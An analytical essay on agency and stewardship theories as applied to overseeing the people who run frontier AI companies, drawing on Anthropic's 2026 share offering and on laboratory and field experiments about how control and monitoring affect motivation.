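# Stewardship and agency assumptions in the oversight of frontier AI companies

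## Two assumptions about the people who run AI companies

Owners, directors, regulators and the public try to influence the people who run a company through boards, audits, voting rights, inspections and laws. Anyone who designs this oversight has to assume something about those people. Economists who work with agency theory assume that managers pursue their own interests where they can, and so need watching. Management scholars developed stewardship theory as an alternative, which holds that many managers want to serve their organisation and that heavy control discourages them. Both theories originally concerned ordinary corporations. They are now relevant to frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In these companies, a wrong assumption may harm people far outside the firm.

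When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it gave its seven co-founders a narrow majority of the votes on many shareholder matters. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company's prospectus described them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

The founders' words alone give an overseer only weak evidence of their motives, because founders who cared only about their own power would have chosen the same ones. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raises a similar problem, asking Anthropic's staff how likely the evidence in front of them is if the company is truthful about itself, and whether they can write down in advance what would make them leave. Sacrifices are stronger evidence for an outsider. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's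 benefit* (2026), the founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth, which someone motivated by money would be reluctant to promise. But that commitment is little evidence of whether they want power, and no evidence of whether their judgement is good.

### Agency theory

The standard statement of agency theory is Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). It opens with a passage from Adam Smith, who expected the directors of joint-stock companies to watch over other people's money less anxiously than partners watch over their own. Smith compared these directors to "the stewards of a rich man", whom he considered careless and wasteful, so the word "steward" has sometimes been used as a criticism.

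Jensen and Meckling define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves delegating some decisions. If each tries to get as much as possible of what they want, the agent will sometimes decide differently from how the principal would have wished. That divergence costs something however the two of them handle it, and the cost has three parts. Suppose a board wants its chief executive to hold back a new model until testing ends. Monitoring costs are what the board spends to keep the chief executive in line, for example on outside testers and regular reports. Bonding costs are what the chief executive spends to reassure the board, perhaps by agreeing to forfeit shares if a launch breaks the rules. The residual loss is the harm that remains because the chief executive still decides some things differently.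 So:

agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Spending on monitoring and bonding reduces the residual loss. If each further dollar achieves less than the last, spending more is worthwhile only until another dollar saves less than a dollar of loss. Agency theorists therefore have no reason to recommend watching people as closely as possible. Even the best arrangement leaves some divergence, so a lapse does not by itself prove that the oversight was badly designed.

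The theory also implies that the founder bears the expected agency cost. When a founder sells shares, buyers foresee that the founder will now bear only part of the cost of any indulgence, so they pay less for the shares. This gives the founder a selfish reason to reduce the agency cost. Jensen and Meckling use this to explain why managers hire independent auditors and publish accounts even when no law requires it. A founder who welcomes outside checks may therefore have good character or may simply want a higher price for the shares.

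Two points of vocabulary cause trouble later if they go unnoticed. Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" very broadly, to include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. It is clearer to keep "monitoring" for observing what someone does and to use "control" for any limit, check or sanction, since people may mind one and not the other. "Self-interest" is broad in their paper too. The manager they describe enjoys money, but also charitable giving, the respect of employees and a bigger computer than the business needs. (In 1976 that was a passing joke. Today it is close to the main item of expenditure at an AI company.)

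Agency theory applies to more than greedy executives and businesses. Jensen and Meckling find agency costs in universities, cooperatives and government bureaus, at every level of management, and in writing their own paper together. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), a reassessment of Jensen's work, traces all of it to one idea, that people pursue their own objectives and organisations have to manage the resulting conflicts. It concludes that Jensen never recanted, though he did change his mind on some things.

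### Stewardship theory

Lex Donaldson and James Davis set out the rival view in 1991. They assumed that executives want to do a good job and look after the company's assets, so they were less concerned with motive than with whether the company's structure gives executives clear authority to act. They therefore argued for letting one person serve as both chair and chief executive.

Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson (1997), in *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management*, then asked what makes a manager a steward, meaning someone who gains more from serving the organisation than from serving themselves. Some factors are psychological. Stewards have strong intrinsic motivation, so they do things for their own sake or because it is right to do them. They identify with the organisation and take its successes and failures personally. They influence others through expertise and personal respect more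 than through rank or the power to punish. The other factors are situational. Stewardship is more likely where managers lead by involving people, the surrounding culture puts the group before the individual, and the gap between the powerful and everyone else is small.

An overseer chooses some of these conditions. A board that replaces discussion with detailed rules changes the situation its managers work in and, if Davis and colleagues are right, may change the managers too.

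Davis, Frankforter and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Test of Stewardship Theory*, surveyed chief executives and directors at 100 listed American companies and found three variables that predicted steward-like behaviour by the chief executive. This supports the idea that such people exist and that one can say something about where to find them, but it does not settle whether companies do better by trusting them. Kuppelwieser (2011), in *Stewardship Behavior and Creativity*, analysed questionnaires from 191 managers in German service companies. Managers showed more stewardship where they had support for their intrinsic motivation and where their relations with their leaders were respectful. Contextual support, which mostly means leaders communicating the organisation's broader mission, had no influence. This last result should interest companies that talk about their mission a great deal,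 but I would not rely on it, because only about 13% of the managers approached replied and they were reporting on themselves.

Kuppelwieser also cites earlier work in which entrepreneurs, who tend to identify with what they have built, act more readily as stewards than as self-interested agents. This gives some general support to Anthropic's description of its founders.

Robert Albanese, Tina Dacin and Ira Harris objected in 1997 that none of this required a new theory. They argued that a steward is an agent whose wishes happen to coincide with the principal's, which agency theory already covers. Jensen and Meckling's broad use of "self-interest" helps their case, since a manager who can enjoy charity and respect could also enjoy the firm's success. Kuppelwieser reports a related argument by Henry Tosi and colleagues that stewards serve the organisation because doing so brings them personal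 rewards. Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson answered that agency theory is about diverging interests, so it does not apply to someone whose interests match the principal's. They added that a theory stretched to cover every possible motive no longer predicts anything.

The critics have a point about the formal framework, since almost any motive can be written into a utility function. But in their plain versions, the two theories predict that when an overseer adds control, agents will behave better, or at worst the same, while stewards may behave worse. That difference can be tested, and it is the one that matters for designing oversight.

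### When to trust, and Hume's knaves

In Davis and colleagues' model, the principal chooses whether to treat the manager as an agent or a steward, the manager chooses which to be, and the result depends on both choices.

| | Manager acts as an agent | Manager acts as a steward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal treats the manager as an agent | Each expects self-interest; control keeps potential costs down | The manager feels frustrated and betrayed |
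| Principal treats the manager as a steward | The manager takes advantage; the principal feels angry and betrayed | Potential performance is at its highest |

Two parties who would both prefer mutual stewardship can still end up in mutual suspicion, because neither wants to risk trusting the other and losing. Whether a principal should take that risk depends partly on p, the probability that the manager is a steward. Let L be the loss that control would prevent if the manager is an agent, and let h be the hidden loss from control, meaning the voluntary effort or candour that a steward withholds once controlled. Trust has the better expected result only if p × h is greater than (1 − p) × L, so p must exceed L/(L + h). That threshold is 50% when L and h are equal and 99% when L is 99 times h.

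This argument for control where a mistake could be catastrophic is weaker than it looks, because h, the hidden harm from control, may be large too. If engineers who feel distrusted stop volunteering their worries about a model, control could suppress the warning that would have prevented the disaster. The arithmetic also assumes that p is fixed, which has long been disputed.

In a 1741 essay on the independence of Parliament, David Hume endorsed the maxim that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He did not think most people were knaves, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. The maxim is a rule for design under uncertainty, since offices outlast their holders and nobody can know who will hold them next. Arguably, an honest official also loses little from a check that only a dishonest one would fail.

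In a 1997 article, *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, the economist Bruno Frey argued that rules based on distrust can crowd out good behavior. Crowding out is the weakening of intrinsic motivation by rewards, penalties or control. People who behave well from conviction infer from such a rule that nobody expected it of them, and may then do only what the rule requires. People who resent distrust may also leave, while those who never minded it stay. Experimenters have found crowding out under some conditions but not others. Where it does occur, it is hard for overseers to notice, because they see only grudging compliance and conclude that the controls were needed all along. Frey did not propose abolishing rules. In his account, much depends on whether people experience a rule as a sign of distrust or as support for what they already wanted to do.

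An institution designed for stewards depends on their character, so each new appointment renews the risk of choosing badly. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the selection of trustees to oversee Anthropic "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### Three relations in one company

Asking whether to trust AI companies is too coarse, and one reason is that a company has no motives. Jensen and Meckling argued that a firm is a legal fiction that connects a set of contracts among individuals, and they warned against thinking of it as a person with intentions. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes a situation where this warning matters. A launch is due, customers have been promised delivery, and the company has reserved computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing,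 the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall that quarter, though all of them may be devoted to the company.

At least three relations matter in such a case, including the one between the public and the company, in which legislators and regulators act for the public. Agency theory fits this relation badly in one respect, because the public never hired the company to do anything. Investors who distrust a founder can pay less for the shares, but people whom a dangerous model might harm have no comparable price to lower. A company therefore has much less self-interested reason to accept checks that protect the public than checks that protect investors, unless law or reputation supplies one.

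Another relation is between the board and the chief executive. Fama and Jensen (1983) offer the classic agency design for it, in which the people who approve and monitor decisions are different from those who propose them and carry them out. They find this design in nonprofits as well as firms. Whether the separation is real depends on what the board knows, much of which it learns from the chief executive.

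The remaining relation is between managers and staff. Most experiments on the hidden cost of control resemble this one, with a boss who can restrict a worker, who can respond by doing less. Their results can't be assumed to hold for a regulator facing a corporation with lawyers, investors and a share price. Likewise, a law that presumes the worst of a company does not require its managers to treat their researchers with suspicion.

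The same person can also be a steward in one relationship and obstruct oversight in another. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees revolted and he returned within days, as Stokel-Walker recounts. Many employees had money at stake, but their revolt need not have been selfish. Loyalty to a leader or to colleagues would have been enough to defeat the board, which had the formal duty of oversight.

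### Loyalty to the organisation and loyalty to the public

Stewardship theorists describe someone who is loyal to an organisation. Kuppelwieser notes that stewardship and agency theory both take shareholders' wealth as the goal. In most firms, the gap between the organisation's good and the public's is modest, and other laws cover much of it. But a frontier AI company may be able to impose very large risks on people who own no part of it. A steward can endanger the public by serving such a company honestly and at personal sacrifice.

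Competition can lead a self-interested executive and a devoted steward to make the same decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a claim that its business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. On his reading, Anthropic will also slow the frontier only as part of an industry-wide effort. An executive who believed this would press ahead, whether for money or for the company's sake. The two motives would look the same from outside, and the public would run the same risk.

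Anthropic's answer is that its mission already includes the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This makes it different from an ordinary firm, and a steward of its mission would sometimes have to act against the business. But experts told ABC News that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, spoke of echo chambers in which people "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". People who identify strongly with a company can easily believe that what helps it win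 also helps everyone else.

Hume argued for presuming knavery partly because people will go further to serve their party than to serve themselves. A sense of honour restrains them when they act alone, but in a group the approval of their own side takes its place. His knave may therefore be a loyal party member with no interest in personal gain.

Controls aimed at selfishness do little to prevent sincere mistakes. A board can forbid self-dealing, claw back bonuses and ask founders to give away their fortunes, but a sincere executive can meet all these requirements and still be wrong about how dangerous the next model is. Catching that mistake takes someone who does not share the executive's attachment to the company and has the standing to disagree. The executive may be right that the public is safer with a careful company at the frontier than with that company out of the race. But this is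 a claim about models, rivals and safeguards, so even an overseer who believes everything the founders say about their motives has to check it, largely with information that the company holds.

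## A laboratory experiment on control and trust

Agency theorists and stewardship theorists disagree about what people do when an overseer adds control. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in an experiment with students in Zurich, reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Many later researchers have copied or modified the experiment. Some of its "agents" behave like stewards, so "worker" is a clearer name for the player who does the giving.

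### The game

The worker starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The worker may give the principal any number of points, and the experimenters double the gift. If the worker gives x points, the two end up with:

worker: 120 − x

principal: 2x

A worker who cares only about money gives nothing, while a gift of 40 points leaves both players with 80. The points stand for effort, which benefits the employer more than it burdens the worker. Before the worker decides, the employer chooses whether to leave the worker free or impose a minimum gift. The players meet once, anonymously, and exchange their points for cash at the end. Each worker names two amounts, one for each choice the employer might make, so the experimenters can see how the same person reacts to both.

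Falk and Kosfeld set the minimum at 5, 10 or 20 points, with different participants each time.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift without control | Average gift with control | Principal's payoff without control | Principal's payoff with control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 53.4 | 50.8 |

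Control reduced the principal's average earnings at every level, though the difference at the highest level is too small to mean much. In *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018) calculated 95% confidence intervals from the original data. With a minimum of 5, control reduced the worker's gift by between 8.5 and 17.4 points. With a minimum of 20, the interval runs from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 3.1.

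The principal earns around 50 points with no control, about 24 with the weakest minimum, and about 51 with the strongest. This is because a higher minimum gets more from selfish workers and limits how much offended workers can withhold. Suppose one selfish worker would give nothing if left free and one generous worker would give 40. A minimum of 5 gains the principal 5 points from the selfish worker, but loses 35 if the generous one takes offence and gives only the minimum. A minimum of 20 gains 20 points from the selfish worker, and the offended one can withhold only 20. On these figures, a principal should either leave workers alone or control them firmly, and a token restriction is the worst choice. Only 26% of principals imposed the minimum of 5.

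If this carried over to AI companies, the requirements to worry about would be weak ones, such as a duty to publish any safety policy at all. A careless company can easily meet such a requirement, and a careful one may come to treat it as all that anyone expects.

### What happened when others repeated it

Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment in 2012 with other student pools. Like Falk and Kosfeld, they found that many workers give less when controlled. But the share who did so was between 41% and 45% in their sessions with a minimum of 10, against 57% in Zurich, and the loss was usually too small to cancel what the principal gained from selfish workers. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner also ran a version with hypothetical points and a flat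 fee for everyone, and there the hidden costs did outweigh the benefits. People may therefore react more strongly against control when doing so costs them no money, which is a reason to give less weight to surveys in which employees predict how badly they would take it.

Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, separated the two effects in their repetition at the University of Mannheim. The minimum of 10 raised the average gift by 8.3 points by forcing stingy workers to give more. It also lowered the average by 6.9 points, because some workers who would have given more than 10 cut back. The net gain of 1.4 points was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An overseer who looked only at the total would have concluded that control had no effect, although it changed the behaviour of a large part of the group, in opposite directions.

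Some of the failed repetitions are weaker evidence against Falk and Kosfeld than they look. Kessler and Leider (2013), in *Finding the Cost of Control*, point out that a 2007 repetition by Hagemann found a loss of 5.3 points from control, almost the same as the 5.5 in Zurich, but had only 30 workers in each version, too few to rule out chance. Burdin and colleagues found a loss of 3.8 points among 38 workers in Massachusetts, with a confidence interval that includes both zero and the Zurich result. Taken together, the repetitions make it likely that control has a hidden cost but unlikely that this cost normally exceeds the benefit.

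### Promises and consent

Kessler and Leider suspected that the results differed because some groups of participants were more generous than others. Control can only discourage existing generosity, and the students in Zurich gave more when left free than students elsewhere. So before each round, the researchers let both players make an unenforceable promise to give 40 points if they turned out to be the worker. Each of the 464 participants played 20 rounds, switching between the two roles, and the minimum was only 4 points.

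When the pair had made no promise, most workers gave almost nothing and control did the principal no harm. In the basic version of the game, control raised gifts slightly. When the worker had offered a promise and the principal had accepted it, workers gave 28.9 points if left free and 23.7 if the principal then imposed the minimum.

The harm disappeared when the rule applied to both players. In one version, a randomly chosen player decided on the minimum before anyone knew who would be the worker, and it bound whoever got that role. Gifts fell by only 2.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance. In another version, the minimum took effect only if both players asked for it. Workers gave 22.2 points when their partner had asked for it and 19.8 when the partner had not. Part of this gap arose because workers who wanted the minimum gave less to a partner who declined it, perhaps suspecting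 that the partner had planned to give nothing.

When Kessler and Leider raised the minimum from 4 points to 10, the loss after a promise shrank to 1.3 points and was no longer significant, much as one would expect from the Zurich figures. Participants who rarely imposed the minimum when acting as principals gave about 4.5 points less when someone imposed it on them, while those who imposed it often hardly reacted. An executive who reads staff messages and requires sign-offs for everything may therefore have less trouble with a board that does the same, though the experiment did not include executives.

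In the experiment, the combination of a promise and a later weak check that one side imposed on the other did damage. The same combination could easily arise between a company and a government, because AI companies have made many voluntary safety commitments. The experiment suggests negotiating the check together with the promise.

### Who is controlled, and what the control protects

Schnedler and Vadovic thought that workers would accept control more readily if they saw it as legitimate, and proposed two circumstances in which they would see it that way. One is that the control is not aimed at a particular person. To test this, they told principals that they had an even chance of facing a computer program that always gave as little as it could. Principals had to decide whether to impose a minimum before knowing whether they faced the program or a person, so imposing it no longer implied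 much about the human worker. In this version, 9% of workers gave less when controlled, compared with 37% in the basic game, and the hidden cost of control fell from 6.9 points to 2.1.

The other circumstance is that the control protects something the principal already has. Here they gave the principal 20 points to start with and let the worker take up to 10 points' worth of effort back, at double the cost to the principal. The final payoffs were exactly those of the basic game, so only the description had changed, from demanding a gift to preventing a theft. Again few workers objected, with 11% giving less under control. (The average hidden cost even turned into a benefit, but this was the work of one participant who gave everything when controlled and nothing otherwise. Leaving that person out does not remove the difference from the basic game.)

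In Schnedler and Vadovic's model, control is legitimate if the worker believes the principal expects at least as much under control as without it, and workers give what they believe the principal expects. These definitions alone imply that legitimate control never makes workers give less. The experiment is therefore informative about the two circumstances, but much less so about legitimacy itself. Schnedler and Vadovic also noticed that nearly everyone expected control in the modified games, which may have been enough to prevent a negative reaction to it.

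Both circumstances are common in AI companies. Limits on who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, protect what the company owns and apply to everyone who works there. A rule that one research team must get its results approved before discussing them has neither advantage.

### Insiders, outsiders and neutral rules

Masella, Meier and Zahn (2012), in *Incentives and Group Identity*, found that control reduced workers' gifts by about the same amount whether it came from their own group or from outsiders, although people might be expected to take it worst from their own side. They divided 128 students into two groups according to their taste in paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, strengthened the groups with a team quiz for prize money, and had them play a similar game. The worker had 24 points, the experimenters tripled each gift, and the minimum was 1 point.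 Workers gave members of their own group 6.1 points if free and 4.9 if controlled, and gave outsiders 3.4 and 2.5.

Control reduced gifts for different reasons within and between groups. Among workers whose gifts were large enough to fall, only 21% expected a principal from their own group to control them, compared with 57% for a principal from the other group. People who had not expected control reacted about twice as strongly, so much of the damage within a group came from disappointment. Between groups, the cause was closer to hostility. Among workers who did expect control, an outsider's restriction reduced gifts by 1.3 points and an insider's by 0.4. A board of old friends could probably avoid much of the damage by announcing its checks in advance. Advance notice would help an outside regulator less, since people already expect it to check and may read ill will into the checks anyway.

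A regulator may have a compensating advantage if it has no stake in the matter. In one variant of their experiment, Falk and Kosfeld fixed the minimum of 10 in advance, so the principal had nothing to decide. Workers gave more than when a principal had chosen the same minimum. Burdin and colleagues added a third player, who decided whether to impose the minimum and received a flat fee regardless of what the worker gave.

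| Who decided | Average gift without control | Average gift with control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The principal | 21.2 | 17.5 |
| A neutral third party | 12.9 | 18.0 |

When the neutral player decided whether to impose the minimum, control raised the average gift by 5 points, and only 2 of the 53 workers gave less because of it. Controlled workers gave about the same amount no matter who had imposed the minimum, but free workers gave much more when the principal had left them free than when the neutral player had. Burdin and colleagues conclude that workers were rewarding trust, and that Falk and Kosfeld mistook the absence of that reward for a punishment. This is hard to reconcile with the Zurich variant, where the impersonal rule produced larger gifts than the principal's own control did. Burdin and colleagues object that workers in that variant never had any freedom to lose. The samples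 are small, and the question remains open.

The distinction still matters for oversight. If people punish distrust, handing control to a neutral body avoids the loss of effort and has little downside. If they reward trust, the neutral body gets only compliance, whereas a board that could impose a check and visibly chooses not to might get effort beyond that. Burdin and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest that principals should keep the power to control without using it, rather than delegate it to consultancies or governments. That advice suits a company that wants more effort from its staff, but for a regulator trying to prevent a disaster, compliance with a demanding minimum may be enough.

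### Why control might demotivate

Economists and psychologists have proposed several explanations, and each implies a different remedy.

In Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson's account, workers take pride in being well thought of, especially by people they respect. A principal who imposes control reveals a low opinion of the worker, and perhaps a selfish character as well, so the worker has less reason to seek that principal's approval. In Dirk Sliwka's account, many workers are conformists who behave decently if they think most of their colleagues do, and they assume the principal knows more than they do about how their colleagues behave. If a company suddenly starts to log every download, an honest engineer will infer that somebody has probably been stealing. In both accounts control does harm by signaling distrust, so it should do less harm when it applies to everyone and clearly doesn't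 single anyone out. Sliwka's conformists, though, could still take a universal rule as a sign that misconduct is common.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole consider what control reveals about the task. If the principal knows more about the work than the worker does, pressure to do it suggests that it is unpleasant or difficult. This cannot explain the laboratory results, because the workers there knew exactly what giving a point would cost them. The effect could occur in a company, however, and at an AI company it might even help, because strict rules for handling a new model suggest to staff that the model is dangerous, which they ought to know.

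Psychologists in the tradition of Edward Deci and Richard Ryan hold that people need to feel that they are the source of their own actions, and that losing this autonomy weakens intrinsic motivation. On that view, it should make no difference who imposes the control. The third-party experiment is evidence against this view, since workers in it lost the same freedom and hardly any reacted badly. A questionnaire measuring how much each worker valued autonomy also didn't predict who would give less. But the workers lost only the freedom to give a stranger fewer than 10 points out of 120. A scientist whose employer forbids publication loses much more, and the experiment can't rule out that autonomy matters in that case.

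### A break-even rule

The earlier threshold for trusting a single manager also works for a whole group. Let s be the share of stewards in the group, b the gain from controlling an agent and c the loss from controlling a steward. Control pays on average as long as

s < b / (b + c)

If b is 100 and c is 10, the threshold is 100/110, or about 91%. Control is then worthwhile even in a group where nine out of ten people are stewards.

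In the Massachusetts results, when the principal held the power to control, 16 of the 38 workers behaved like stewards and gave 17.4 points less if controlled, while 14 behaved like agents and gave 9.7 points more. The other 8 did not react. So b is 9.7, c is 17.4, and control raises the average gift only if fewer than 36% of those who react are stewards. The actual share was 53%, and control lowered the average gift. When a neutral third party held the power, the threshold was 73% and the share of stewards was 6%, so control was clearly worthwhile.

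The students came from the same university and were assigned to versions of the game that differed only in who made the decision, yet the share of stewards fell from about half to almost none. So s depends partly on the arrangement the overseer chooses, which makes it hard to treat s as a fact about people that the overseer could measure first and then plug into the formula.

Control may also change s over time, by crowding out good motives or driving stewards to leave. The simple rule handles this badly because it assumes that control prevents all the harm an agent might do. It counts a loss of c for every steward under control and no loss for an agent, so turning stewards into agents would look like an improvement. Take a company with 80 stewards and 20 agents, and keep b at 100 and c at 10. Control prevents losses of 2,000 and causes losses of 800, a net gain of 1,200. Now suppose each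 agent also does 200 worth of harm that control does not prevent. Each steward who becomes an agent then causes a loss of 200 instead of 10, and seven such conversions are enough to wipe out the gain. If the unprevented harm is only 50 per agent, it takes 30 conversions. How much an overseer should worry about crowding out thus depends on how much of the possible harm control fails to prevent, and in research on new AI models that could be most of it.

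Long exposure to control might instead make people mind it less. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, designed an internet experiment to test the hypothesis that East Germans, having lived under a coercive state, developed less aversion to control than West Germans. If so, c would shrink as checks became routine in a company, and its value in the first year of a new regime would overstate its value in later years.

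The rule also relies on averages, which suits an employer who loses a little from each lazy worker better than it suits a regulator who fears one catastrophic decision. It leaves out the cost of running the control. And it covers only two choices, control or no control, although holding a power in reserve may work better than either.

### Students and executives

One of the few experiments with chief executives supports that last possibility. In *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, Fehr and List (2004) compared 76 chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee-milling industry with 126 students. The principal could send the other player up to 10 units of money, which tripled on the way, and named the amount he wanted back. In some sessions he could also threaten a fine of 4 units if the other player returned less. Each unit paid executives ten times as much as it paid students, and the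 executives earned $65 on average.

The executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than the students. In both groups, threatening the fine made people return less. They returned the most when the principal could have threatened the fine but chose not to, even more than in sessions where no fine existed. Yet 60% of the executives and 80% of the students who could threaten the fine did so.

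This answers one objection to the student experiments, that hardened businesspeople would behave more selfishly and be less sensitive to distrust. It does not answer the objection about stakes. For an hour's work, $65 is more than a token payment, but it is negligible to a person whose shares may be worth billions, and no experimenter can afford to test how such a person would react to stakes of that size. The executives also remained anonymous and had no further dealings with each other, whereas a chief executive and a board work together for years and have reputations to protect.

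The players also have different options. An offended student gives 10 points where he might have given 40, and the experimenters record the exact number. An offended chief executive can delay a report, lobby the legislature, replace an awkward director or threaten to leave with half the staff. A steward who has spent years building an organisation is also not much like a student giving points to a stranger, and might forgive a clumsy check for the sake of the mission or take it far more personally than a student would.

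## Monitoring at work: a call centre, airline captains and a day-care fine

The minimum gift in the laboratory games simply restricted what people could do. Employers more often observe what people do, pay them for doing it, or fine them for failing to, and each could affect motivation differently. People who know someone is observing them may take more care or feel distrusted. Payment gives people an extra reason to act, which may displace the reason they already had. A fine can express blame, but it also puts a price on the offence. Economists have tested all three outside the laboratory, on employees at work and parents collecting children from day care.

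### A call centre that secretly changed its checks

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, studied a company that raised money for charities by telephone from 16 sites. Callers earned a bonus that rose with the number of pledges they reported. They could earn more by inventing pledges, because the company's computers could not trace an unpaid pledge back to the caller. To deter this, the company rang back some supposed donors and deducted false pledges from the caller's pay. Each check cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to know how few checks would be enough.

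The company had cut the share of pledges it checked from 25% to 10% over about a year. In June 1994 it cut the share again, to 5%, at 12 sites. At the other four it went back to checking 25%, but passed on only some of the results, so that the rate appeared to be 10%, 5%, 2% or zero. This let the company count false pledges that callers believed nobody had noticed. Neither the callers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment.

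The company counted a pledge as suspicious if the number was disconnected or the person who answered denied having promised anything. The table covers 156 callers at the four sites during the last week before they could notice the change and the week after.

| Checking rate that callers could observe | Callers | Suspicious pledges, week before | Suspicious pledges, week after | Callers whose number rose |
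| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (unchanged) | 27 | 17 | 28 | 9 |
| 5% | 50 | 41 | 54 | 11 |
| 2% | 40 | 32 | 11 | 4 |
| 0% | 39 | 81 | 124 | 16 |

These two weeks alone are weak evidence, because suspicious pledges also rose at the site where nothing had changed, and the site where checks seemed to stop already had the most. The longer record is more convincing. With no visible checks, suspicious pledges rose by about 3 for every 100 genuine ones, compared with an average of 2. Cutting the checking rate from 25% to 10% had made much less difference. The company later swapped some of the rates between sites, so Nagin and colleagues could compare the same callers under different rates. Callers made about 0.7 more suspicious pledges the following week for each one they got away with. Pledges that failed only because the donor changed their mind showed no such pattern, so bad luck does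 not explain the result.

The typical caller made almost no suspicious pledges in a week, while the worst 5% made several. When callers who had told a survey that the company treated them well got away with a suspicious pledge, their suspicious pledges rose by 0.9 the next week, compared with 1.6 for callers with a lower opinion of the company. Fear of losing a good job does not seem to explain who stayed honest, because callers who expected trouble finding a similar job cheated more when they got away with it. Nagin and colleagues therefore lean towards conscience as the explanation, though they can't rule out that some callers expected trouble finding work because they knew they had poor self-control.

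So the call centre employed both agents and stewards, and checks restrained the agents. It is unknown whether checking the stewards did the company any harm. The callers noticed that the deductions had stopped, but nobody told them that the company had decided to trust them, so they had no gesture of trust to repay. The researchers also counted false pledges rather than extra effort. The experiment therefore gives some idea of the break-even rule's b, the gain from controlling an agent, but almost none of its c, the loss from controlling a steward.

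An AI company faces a similar problem if it rewards engineers for launching on time and takes their word that they ran the safety tests. Occasional checks on those claims might help a good deal, but if the company quietly stopped checking, the engineers would probably soon find out. Nagin and colleagues roughly calculated that, even with 10% checking, a caller who invented four pledges a week would have a 25% chance of getting through a week with none reported. The chance that three such callers would all have a clean week was 1.6%, so if they compared notes and found that they all had, they would soon guess that nobody was checking.

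In Nagin and colleagues' model, both the bonus and the checks depend on whether the company can count on its workers to be honest. If all of them are honest, it can pay them the full value of each extra pledge and check nothing. Otherwise it has to check, and should also pay a smaller bonus, because a bonus rewards invented pledges as well as real ones. An AI company that cannot easily verify safety work could likewise reduce the reward for finishing it quickly.

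### Captains who knew the airline was measuring their fuel

Airline captains resemble the senior staff of an AI company much more than telephone fundraisers do. Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2018), in *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, studied all 335 eligible captains at Virgin Atlantic. On average, they were 52, had been with the airline for 17 years and earned around $200,000. Captains have the final say on how much fuel to load and how to fly the route, and they take great pride in their skill. Gosnell and colleagues therefore thought monitoring might demotivate them, citing Falk and Kosfeld's experiment.

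In January 2014 the airline told every captain that it would measure three fuel-saving habits for a study: adjusting the fuel load correctly once the aircraft's final weight was known, using no more fuel in the air than the flight plan projected, and shutting down an engine while taxiing to the gate. The airline had already been recording all three for at least a year, so the announcement made the captains aware that they were being watched without making their behaviour any more visible.

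One group of captains heard nothing further. The rest received a monthly letter at home with their own results. Some letters also included personal targets, and captains in one group earned £10 for a charity for each target they met.

| Habit | Share of flights before the study | Change among captains who were only monitored | Further change with personal targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct fuel load | 42% | +3.3 points | +2.5 points |
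| Efficient flight | 31% | +13.2 points | +4.7 points |
| Engine off while taxiing | 34% | +3.8 points | +8.8 points |

The effect of targets on fuel loading could be due to chance, but chance would not easily explain the other changes in the table. Over eight months the airline saved about 7,800 tons of fuel, worth $6.1 million, mostly from monitoring alone. Donations to charity added nothing to the effect of the targets. Routine simulator training had no measurable effect on the same habits, which suggests that captains already knew how to save fuel but had not been giving it much attention.

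The captains did not seem to resent this. Of the 60% who answered a survey afterwards, 79% wanted the airline to continue this kind of management and 6% preferred the old arrangement. Captains who received letters and targets were no less satisfied with their jobs than those who were only monitored. But since the airline monitored everyone, the survey cannot show whether monitoring itself affected captains' job satisfaction.

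The lack of an unmonitored group also weakens the main result. The airline and the union insisted on telling all the captains, so Gosnell and colleagues had to compare the same people before and after the announcement. Captains learned from it which habits the airline cared about, and that information alone may have produced some of the improvement. In the six months after the study, the share of efficient flights was 23.9 points above its original level, a bigger gain than during the study. Captains may have formed a habit or assumed that the monitoring continued, but something else at the airline may also have been changing.

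Even so, this is good evidence against the idea that proud professionals can't tolerate observation. It probably helped that the union reviewed the plans in advance, the airline left pay alone, and captains could still burn extra fuel whenever they judged it necessary. No target went above 90% of flights, which left room for such exceptions. An AI company that logged its researchers' work without consulting them and used the logs in pay reviews could get a very different reaction.

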